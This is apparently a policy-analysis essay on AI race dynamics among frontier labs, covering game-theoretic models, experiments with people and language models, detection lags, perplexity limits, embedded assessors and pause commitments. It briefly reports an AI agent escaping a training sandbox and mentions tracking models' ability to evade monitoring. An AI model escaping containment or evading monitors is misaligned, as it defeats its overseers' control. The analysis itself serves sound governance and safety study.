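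A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8 for players who had just played Safe. The effect was larger for those who had just played Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that Unsafe play spreads through retaliation or self-defence, as it would among players using tit for tat.

This is the best-supported of the three findings, but it is weaker in the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. There, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 and is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect pairs that tended to play Unsafe throughout.

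The effect of position is weaker. The −0.296 estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, when players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. After both had chosen Unsafe, the estimate has the opposite sign, at about +0.2 for each step ahead. In a simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect in all situations, the effect is not significant. So the experiment gives some reason to think that a player who falls behind will end a period of mutual restraint, but much less reason to think that players who are behind are more reckless in general.

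The experiment also can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because every participant had a rival. A version in which people developed the technology alone would have provided a comparison.

### The game the participants were playing

The payoffs show how much the risk should have mattered. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so if both players are always Safe, each expects 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. If both are always Unsafe, each expects 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. If one is always Unsafe and the other always Safe, the Unsafe player expects 121.6, again multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, and the Safe player expects 5.4.

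| Maximum risk | R | T | P | S | Game | Tipping share of Safe players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | none |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt | 3% |

Between 13.2% and 51.5%, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Always playing Safe is an equilibrium above 51.5%, and always playing Unsafe is an equilibrium below 92.1%. Both are equilibria between 51.5% and 92.1%, so the game is a Stag Hunt in that range.

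People played Unsafe just over half the time at both 60% and 90% risk. If they had chosen between these two strategies according to their payoffs, they should have played Unsafe far less often at 90%. Someone unsure of their rival had good reason to play Unsafe at 60%, but at 90% even the slightest trust made Safe the better choice.

One possible reason is that they had better options than always playing Safe. A player can beat a rival who is always Safe by choosing Unsafe once, gaining half a step, and then playing Safe for the rest of the race. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds has only a 10% chance of causing a setback, so the player expects about 99 points instead of 59. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can respond to each other.

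Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a game with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, tit for tat starting with Safe, and tit for tat starting with Unsafe. At 10% and 60%, the only equilibria are always Unsafe and the tit for tat that starts with Unsafe. Players using either strategy always play Unsafe against each other, so the game at 60% is no longer a Stag Hunt. At 90%, the only equilibrium is the tit for tat that starts with Safe.

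That last result depends on an unusual rule that protects a player who falls behind. As in the 2019 race model, a player who starts with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival never makes up the first half step, but here that player also never risks a setback. The player collects about 17 points over nine rounds, while two players who are always Unsafe expect 6.8 each. In a race to superintelligence, falling behind would not protect a lab if the winner lost control.

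The same four strategies also fail to explain what people did, at least if players learn quickly from their payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* rebuilds the evolutionary model, which, like the 2019 model, works by imitation. At its main settings, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of the time at the three risk levels. Participants chose it 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% of the time.

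Fernández Domingos and Han got a closer fit by making imitation much weaker and random changes of strategy more common. With their best-fitting value, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The model can then match the pattern across the three risk levels, but mostly because payoffs have so little influence. A simpler reading of the data is that people noticed their rival's moves and the prize, and paid little attention to a risk they would face only at the end.

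Frontier labs have more time to think than online participants playing for a few pounds, and they can talk to each other, so they might respond more to risk. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that labs will hold back as soon as the payoffs favour it, because participants' behaviour changed little even when the payoffs changed a lot.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, language models played this game in place of people. The main comparison covers seven models, several of them small and cheap, each playing against a copy of itself. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

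| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano looks the most human by this measure, but different factors predict its choices. A rival's last move was by far the most useful predictor of what people did next, with 48% of the predictive weight, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in this respect, at 51%, though it played much more safely than they did.

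Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the payoffs. It played Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also chose Safe at 60%, where the simple two-strategy game is a Stag Hunt. But it was playing against a copy of itself, which is about as trustworthy as a partner can be, so two labs using different models couldn't count on the same result.

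The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using the two GPT models. When GPT-5-nano had no instructions about its character, it played Unsafe 19.7% of the time when it was in the lead and 33.1% when it was last, which matches the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the order reversed, and leaders played Unsafe 63.2% of the time compared with 50.2% for players in last place. The researchers suspect that selection explains this, since a player who often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so tends to become the leader. The same problem affects any attempt to infer from real labs' behaviour whether being ahead makes them careful.

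Wording had a larger effect than position. Switching from the most cautious description of the executive to the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, changing the story around the game but not its rules shifted Unsafe play by up to 34 points. That model recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out an expected payoff only 17% of the time, so some of its choices were probably not strategic.

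These results bear on what would happen if the people who run labs asked a model for advice, or let agents decide how fast to proceed. They aren't evidence about how those people would behave on their own. The outcome would depend heavily on which model they used and how they described the situation to it. The researchers didn't test the stronger models' comprehension in the same way, so it's unclear whether better models would be less sensitive to the description.

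### Strategy games

Role-playing exercises give players far more freedom. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, every team allocates its research effort and chooses up to two other actions of any kind, which it can keep secret. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance.

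No team delayed deploying the game's most advanced AI over immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this option in almost every game. Companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but put off safety until the end themselves. Some groups paused development before the most advanced systems were within reach, and those games often turned out better. This timing fits the repeated games, in which restraint was hardest to keep in the last round.

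In quite a few games, the runner-up team attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, often through hacking and sometimes with military force. None of the payoff tables allows for such attacks, but Katzke and Futerman predicted that states would make them. A large lead is therefore less safe than in Roussel's model, where the worst a laggard can do is race.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and they often broke the agreements they made. In some games, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources chose not to. So strong teams broke agreements too, although the Subversion case might suggest that only weak teams with nothing to lose would do so.

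The evidence for these patterns is weak. Three people designed the game, ran the sessions and later recalled what had happened, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game mainly to teach people about the risks of AI, and they deliberately made AI progress in it fast. Teams also had victory conditions and a final turn, so players could take risks with the world without facing the consequences that the head of a lab would face.

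The exercises can't show how often real labs would cheat or attack, but they are more useful for finding moves that a formal model leaves out. The most important of these for a lab's lead is theft. Teams stole research or the AI models themselves in almost every game, and a leader sometimes discovered near the end that its advantage was gone. A lab that expects theft has less reason to think it can pause and keep its lead.

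## What labs can see of each other

The threat of retaliation deters a lab from racing only if its rivals would find out in time. The repeated games described earlier assume that each lab learns after every round what the other did. Suppose a lab notices a breach only after n rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lab that races against a rival playing grim trigger then gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round. Restraint yields at least as high a discounted total only if δⁿ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.9, this condition holds for detection lags of up to six rounds, and at δ = 0.75, for lags of up to two.

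### Released models, internal models and intentions

A lab can test a rival's models the day they are released, but these show only what the rival had finished some time before. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart of the company's progress that included three internal models, from August, September and November. None was public yet, and the November model scored well above Anthropic's best released one, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A rival that watched only releases would have learned of the August model at least three months late.

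Perplexity, one measure of progress, captures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studied figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. By this measure, a three-month lag in seeing a rival's models now hides as much progress as a 21-month lag did before.

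A lab could know everything about a rival's models and still not know its plans. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. That assurance concerns the rival's next training run, which a lab can only guess at from past runs. A wrong guess matters less when detection is fast, because the lab soon learns of its mistake.

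### How much delay restraint can survive

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In an extension, new capability stays inside a firm for a fixed time L before it goes into the firm's products. Only then can the rival see it, and only then does it start to earn profit and create risk. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can therefore race unnoticed for time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival cannot close if both firms then race.

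The value of breaking the arrangement depends on how soon the rival notices. It ranges from the value of mutual racing, if the rival notices at once, to the value of racing forever against a rival that paces, if it never notices. The table shows both extremes for the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5, constant hazard), in which pacing is worth 0.400 at every hazard. L* is the longest detection lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

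| Hazard (λ) | Breaking, noticed at once | Breaking, never noticed | Longest lag (L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.556 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.370 | any |

At a hazard of 0.3, breaking pays even if the rival responds immediately, because both firms prefer mutual racing to pacing. No amount of openness can help them. At 1.2, breaking doesn't pay even if the rival never finds out, so each firm paces for its own sake and the lag is irrelevant. Secrecy matters only between the two cutoffs of the basic model, which are 0.5 and 1.0 here. Proposition 4 states the result for that range: joint pacing is an equilibrium if and only if the lag is at most L*. With these numbers,

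L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ).

L* rises with the hazard because the breaker runs a greater risk while it races in secret and faces a worse race once its rival responds. Restraint can therefore survive slower detection when the technology is more dangerous. Better observation makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

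To convert L* to months, suppose that both firms' profits would double in a year of mutual racing. One unit of model time is then about 17 months. The firms can tolerate a lag of 3.4 months at a hazard of 0.7 (a 38% chance of disaster per year of racing) and 10.5 months at a hazard of 0.9 (46% per year). These firms are extremely impatient. Patience matters again once punishment arrives late, so more patient firms could tolerate a longer lag. For example, lowering r from 3 to 2 raises L* from 0.20 to 0.32 at a hazard of 0.7.

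A lag also increases the trust that pacing requires, well before it reaches L*. Suppose two level firms each choose between always racing and pacing until they see the other race. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm needs the following confidence that its rival will pace:

| Detection lag | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.2 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 87% |
| 0.61 | 100% |

Racing becomes the safer choice once the lag exceeds about 0.13, roughly a fifth of L*. On the same calendar, that is a little over two months, compared with ten and a half for L*.

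This result depends heavily on the assumption that hidden models are harmless until release. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused its training in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it), so a model can evidently cause trouble before release. If hidden models were as dangerous as released ones, secret racing would not benefit a lab at any lag in the example, provided the hazard was above the lower cutoff, because the lab would bear the extra risk from the start but have to wait for the extra profit. That danger deters a lab only if its leaders believe in it, and a lab that races in secret probably thinks its own models are under control.

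### False alarms

In Fudenberg and Koh's extension, firms observe each other with a delay but without error. Real evidence will sometimes be misleading. A lab that moves chips to a large safety experiment might look like it is starting a new training run, and a model's test scores might jump because the questions leaked.

Under grim trigger, a single sign of racing starts a permanent race, even if neither lab has raced. If both labs see such a false sign in 5% of rounds of the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at δ = 0.9, restraint has a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. Grim trigger is then worth 23.8 to each lab, compared with 30 if there were no false signs and 10 if both labs raced from the beginning.

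The labs could agree that if they see a sign that one of them is racing, they will all race for only a few rounds and then return to restraint. This protects more of the value of cooperation but weakens the threat. A lab that breaks the arrangement immediately gains 2 (5 instead of 3), so to deter this, its expected later loss has to be at least 2.

| Response to a sign of racing | Value of the arrangement | Later loss from a breach |
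|---|---|---|
| Race for 1 round | 29.1 | 1.6 |
| Race for 2 rounds | 28.4 | 3.0 |
| Race for 3 rounds | 27.8 | 4.1 |
| Race for ever | 23.8 | 11.8 |

One round of racing is too mild a punishment to deter a breach. Two rounds are enough, and they preserve most of the payoff the labs would get without mistakes, but they are only just enough. If the payoff from racing alone were 7 instead of 5, the immediate gain would be 4 and the labs would need three rounds. Grim trigger would deter a breach in either case.

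The labs may also see different things. Suppose both play tit for tat and Lab A wrongly thinks that Lab B has raced. A races in the next round, and B answers in the round after that, when A has returned to restraint. They keep taking turns racing until another mistake changes the pattern, and each averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. A lab can end the cycle by occasionally ignoring an apparent breach. At δ = 0.9 it can ignore about one in four. If it ignored many more, its rival would gain by racing once and then returning to restraint.

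Forgiveness is less risky in a Stag Hunt, where a lab has no reason to break the arrangement even if nobody would punish it. Rivals that suspect a breach can wait for better evidence without encouraging one. By waiting, they risk falling behind a lab that has misjudged the danger or never trusted them.

Missed breaches are the opposite error. If a breach triggers a visible sign with probability d, and a false sign appears with probability ε, grim trigger supports restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma when

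δ ≥ 1 / (1 + d − 2ε).

If the chance of a false alarm, ε, is 5%, the required weight, δ, is 0.53 when the labs notice every breach and 0.71 when they notice half. If a sign of racing is no more likely after a breach than without one, no δ is high enough to sustain restraint. Waiting for a second, independent sign before responding would cut the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 0.25%, but it would give a racing lab an extra round, which raises the required weight from 0.5 to 0.71 even with perfect signals.

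### Limits on perplexity

A perplexity of 8 means that a model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers usually report its logarithm, the pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

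Altman and Brockman built on this on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes agreed limits on how capable AI can be relative to people, with safeguards before each step. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the common measure, but Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

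A numerical limit reduces one kind of error, because it leaves labs less room to argue about what counts as a breach. It doesn't shorten the lag unless somebody outside the lab measures perplexity soon after pretraining. An outsider who did so could discover a breach before the model was finished or released. Publication did shorten the lag when OpenAI's chart included an internal model from November. But OpenAI chose when to publish, and a lab breaking an agreement could choose not to.

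*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A lab using such a limit to monitor its rivals would have flagged GPT-4.5 and missed o3.

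Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could change its training to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan wants labs to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

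These additions would reduce error, but not all of them would shorten the lag. Loss is available at the end of pretraining, whereas nobody can measure a model's final capability until reinforcement learning is well advanced. The two proposals therefore fit together fairly well, with loss as an early but unreliable warning and the later tests as confirmation. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of perplexity, so the disagreement is mostly about how far a limit can rely on perplexity alone.

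Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but catching subtler ones would require experts who could read a lab's training code and data. If a lab trained its models to do something other than predict the next piece of text, it might not be clear what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues are less worried about comparing labs. OpenAI measured its models on private code that rivals cannot use, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test.

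They are more concerned about overhang, meaning better training methods that labs discover during a slowdown but don't use. A lab that later broke the limit could apply them all and quickly reach the point where it would have been without the slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a secret lead grows only as fast as a firm can race, but an overhang would let the firm jump ahead. Suppose each firm has stored up as much progress as it would make in 0.1 units of racing, and can use it as soon as it starts to race. At a hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag falls from 0.61 to 0.07. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing is no longer an equilibrium even with instant detection. The longer a limit lasts, the larger the store becomes, so labs would need increasingly good monitoring to keep the arrangement as stable as it was at the start.

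Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, ideally alongside restrictions on research into better training methods. They expect a slowdown to give useful extra time even if labs later recover some of the lost progress, and they think labs could amend the standard after noticing obvious gaming.

### Assessors inside the labs

An assessor with access to a lab's internal work can see a new model long before its release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this role for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and argue that firms could benefit from committing to such openness. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR,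 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, a lag of about a month. Anyone waiting for the release of Anthropic's August model faced a lag of more than three months. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

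That reason is legitimate. A lab's rivals need to know whether it is racing, but the details that would convince them may also help them race. An assessor can share its conclusion and keep the details secret, provided the rivals trust the assessor. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which gives readers some protection against a misleading report. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could judge both by the same standard.

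Embedded assessors therefore shorten the lag more than any other measure the labs adopted in autumn 2026, but it is less clear how much they reduce error. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to put it together. METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is harder to determine than whether a lab has crossed an agreed limit, but the labs have not yet agreed on a limit. A right to delay publication could also undo part of the benefit. If the labs can tolerate a lag of two months, a six-week delay would use up most of it.

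What assessors measure affects how early they can warn of a breach. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The division of computing power may be the most useful for detecting a breach, because a lab that intends to race has to assign chips to the work before the work produces a model. It is the closest an outsider is likely to get to observing the lab's intentions. The other two measurements are more useful for judging how dangerous a race would be than for telling whether one has started.

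### Verifying compute and training

Outsiders can also monitor the hardware. Frontier training requires large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use so much electricity that big data centres are hard to hide. Some proposals for an international agreement would track these chips from the factory onwards and cap the number of calculations in any training run. Monitoring hardware could considerably shorten the lag in detecting a rival that was building a new data centre, because construction takes many months and is visible in satellite images.

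Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, and reinforcement learning looks especially like ordinary use because the model spends much of its time generating answers. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, and that the lab keep a record of its training. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the recorded training to see whether they produced the saved snapshots.

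A system like this would reduce error, since it would be hard to make a false record match the snapshots. It would shorten the lag only if inspections were frequent, and labs would first have to install it across their data centres. *Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees signed, calls for an effort to build tools for a slowdown, which suggests that the signatories didn't consider the existing tools ready.

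A cap on training calculations could also miss the most important progress. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, revealed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, many of them far fewer. A cap at 10²⁶ would have allowed these models, which according to 机器之心 included some that advanced the frontier. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. As efficiency improves, inspectors who only count calculations will miss more breaches, even if they count quickly.

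Rivals can study satellite images and chip sales without a lab's consent, whereas perplexity scores and embedded assessors require it. If a lab has refused to join any agreement, the images and sales may be the only early evidence about it.

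## Conditional promises and the problem of moving first

A lab that can show its rivals what it is doing can hold back first and let them respond, instead of choosing at the same time they do. Whether they follow or take advantage depends on whether they expect to do better by matching its restraint or by racing ahead.

### When the rival can see the first move

In the running example (W = 10, L = −10, D = −90), suppose Lab A chooses first, Lab B sees the choice, and A can't reverse it. At a 12% risk of catastrophe, the race is a Stag Hunt. If A holds back, B gets 0 by holding back too and −2 by racing, so B holds back. If A races, B gets −10.8 by racing and −19.6 by holding back, so B races. A therefore gets 0 by holding back and −10.8 by racing, so it should hold back. To make that choice, A only has to know how B sees the payoffs, whereas each lab had to be 81% sure the other would hold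 back when they chose at the same time.

At a 5% risk, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and holding back first fails. If A holds back, B gets 5 by racing and only 0 by holding back, so B races and A gets −14, compared with −4.5 if A had raced.

A lab often won't know how its rival sees the risk. Suppose A puts the risk at 12% and thinks B either agrees or puts it at 5%, in which case B will race whatever A does. A should move first if it is at least 45% sure that B agrees, since the threshold is now (P − S)/(R − S), or 8.8/19.6. This is much lower than 81% because racing is less attractive when the rival can see it and won't hold back in response.

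Amodei argues that moving first can benefit a lab even if its rival isn't worried about the risk. In his "Race to the Top", a lab known for responsible practices attracts better recruits, and its competitors copy the practices to win them back. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. The recruiting advantage would raise S, the payoff to a lab that holds back alone. If a reputation for caution were worth 3 to such a lab, A would need to be only 35% sure that B would also hold back. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

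### A pause that can end

A short pause limits the first mover's loss, as a small trial round did in the repeated game. Suppose A pauses for the first tenth of the race and resumes if nobody follows. If the loss is proportional to the length of the pause, then at a 12% risk it falls from 8.8 to 0.88, and A needs to be only 7.5% sure that B will follow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at a 5% risk, the loss falls from 9.5 to 0.95.

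The loss may not be proportional to the length of the pause, however. A lab that is one month ahead and stops all development for six weeks comes back two weeks behind, but stopping only one activity may set it back far less. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

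A pause can also be too short to work. If rivals need two months to confirm that a lab has stopped, a six-week pause ends before any of them could reasonably have joined it, and the lab may wrongly conclude that none of them wanted to.

A pause that sacrifices little is also weak evidence of a lab's intentions, because a lab in a Prisoner's Dilemma would gain by giving up 0.95 in payoff to trick a rival into holding back. The rival is protected mainly by its ability to resume too, so both labs are safer if they renew the pause for short periods and check on each other before each renewal.

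Some people doubt that a pause is reversible. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so "a pause probably equals an AI winter". Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk of an extremely long pause, because people would hardly forget about something so valuable. Both are discussing a general halt, which would shock investors much more than a short delay at one company. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after it disclosed its six-week delay, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Investors evidently didn't treat that delay as a disaster, but one morning's trading doesn't show how they would react to a year without a new model.

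### Three kinds of commitment

The table compares what Lab A gets from three commitments at a 12% risk.

| Lab A's commitment | Rival holds back too | Rival keeps racing | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | 0 | −19.6 | 45% |
| Trial pause (a tenth of the race) | 0 | −11.7 | 7.5% |
| Promise to pause if the rival does | 0 | −10.8 | none |

If labs A and B each promise to pause once the other has, both can keep their promises and never pause. The promise looks best for A because A loses nothing by it if B keeps racing, but it also gives B no pause to follow.

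A conditional promise can make restraint worthwhile for a rival in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which an unconditional pause can't do. Suppose B puts the risk at 5% but is certain that A will match whatever it does. B must then choose between mutual restraint, worth 0, and mutual racing, worth −4.5, so it holds back. But if A also puts the risk at 5%, it would rather break its promise and get 5 by racing while B holds back, so B should believe the promise only if a law or contract enforces it. If A puts the risk at 12%, it wants to keep the promise but has to convince B of that.

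### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay criticizing a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition of SURA supporters as people who believe that companies worried about AI must stop even if the race continues without them, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others. Alexander objects that these supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

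Alexander supports restraint if others join in. In a later reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. In his earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, he mocks an opponent who keeps mistaking a proposed mutual pause for a unilateral one.

Alexander starts from the premise that a global pause, which he calls Plan A, would be best but probably won't happen. Much of the remaining hope therefore lies in Plan C, in which the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe before releasing it. Mowshowitz accepts this premise and calls it Alexander's strongest point. But Plan C requires a lead, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on this safety work.

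Plan C also makes Plan A harder to reach. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, since in both, the supposed good side accelerates to stay ahead of the bad one. A rival can't easily tell a lab that races in order to be careful later from one that simply wants to win, so seeing either gives it less reason to expect restraint.

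The next premise is that stopping alone ruins Plan C. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, explains why this might be so. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and a company needs a lead to take them on. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

This premise is a strong argument against an unconditional pause but a much weaker one against a trial pause. Suppose a careful lab has a 12% risk of losing control of its AI and its less careful rival has a 30% risk. For the careful lab, mutual restraint is worth 0, mutual racing −18, and holding back alone −34, which fits Alexander's ranking. The lab should pause unconditionally only if it thinks its rival is at least 47% likely to follow. For a trial pause that loses a tenth as much, an 8% chance is enough.

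### Irving's reply

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made this distinction on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea, and says that Alexander admits this deep into his own essay. Irving's version supplies the plan that Alexander says is missing. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. If this doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes.

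Irving also answers the worry that careful companies would lose their safety staff. In his version, capability researchers move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. Whether individual employees should quit is still disputed. Alexander thinks quitting does little good, while Mowshowitz thinks it obviously helps to raise the alarm. The best recent evidence is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Within about a week, Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development. But they had other reasons, including a serious security breach at OpenAI, so it's hard to say how much Coxon's resignation contributed.

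Alexander also argues that SURA makes sense only for people who hold certain beliefs, for example that alignment is almost hopeless during a race, or that taking part in the race is wrong in itself. Mowshowitz replies that even if all those beliefs were false, there could be other reasons to stop. One such reason comes from the sequential game, where at a 12% risk a lab can do well by stopping first simply because its rival will follow.

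Irving argues that a company would not agree more readily to "we will pause if the others do" than to "we will pause". The conditional promise requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals and on game-theoretic reasoning about what that evidence means, and he says companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A company that pauses on its own can define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects.

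A sincere lab may still fail to keep a conditional promise. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has paused. A then sees a sign, such as a fall in B's electricity use, that would appear 80% of the time if B had paused and 30% of the time if it hadn't. A's confidence rises to 73%. At a 12% risk, A needs 81% confidence to pause, so it keeps racing even if B has stopped.

Irving's trial pause doesn't avoid this problem entirely. A lab can start the pause without knowing anything about its rivals, but it has to judge whether they have followed before it can decide whether to resume. That can be hard to tell, because a rival might cancel one training run and expand another, or slow down for reasons of its own. The trial's advantage is that at least one lab has already stopped when this question comes up. If that lab resumes only on clear evidence that others are still racing, uncertainty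 about what they are doing prolongs the pause.

### Words and actions in 2026

All of these commitments appeared in some form in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, so its rivals could no longer count on it to stop first. Critics of the company were still citing the decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

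In June, Anthropic made a conditional promise instead. If other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed or paused, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) lists the conditions: several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, each able to verify that the others had stopped, with rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a lab slowing down alone could make things worse if less cautious developers carried on. The promise depended on a verification system that nobody had yet built, so Anthropic gave up nothing by promising, and the promise was close to cheap talk.

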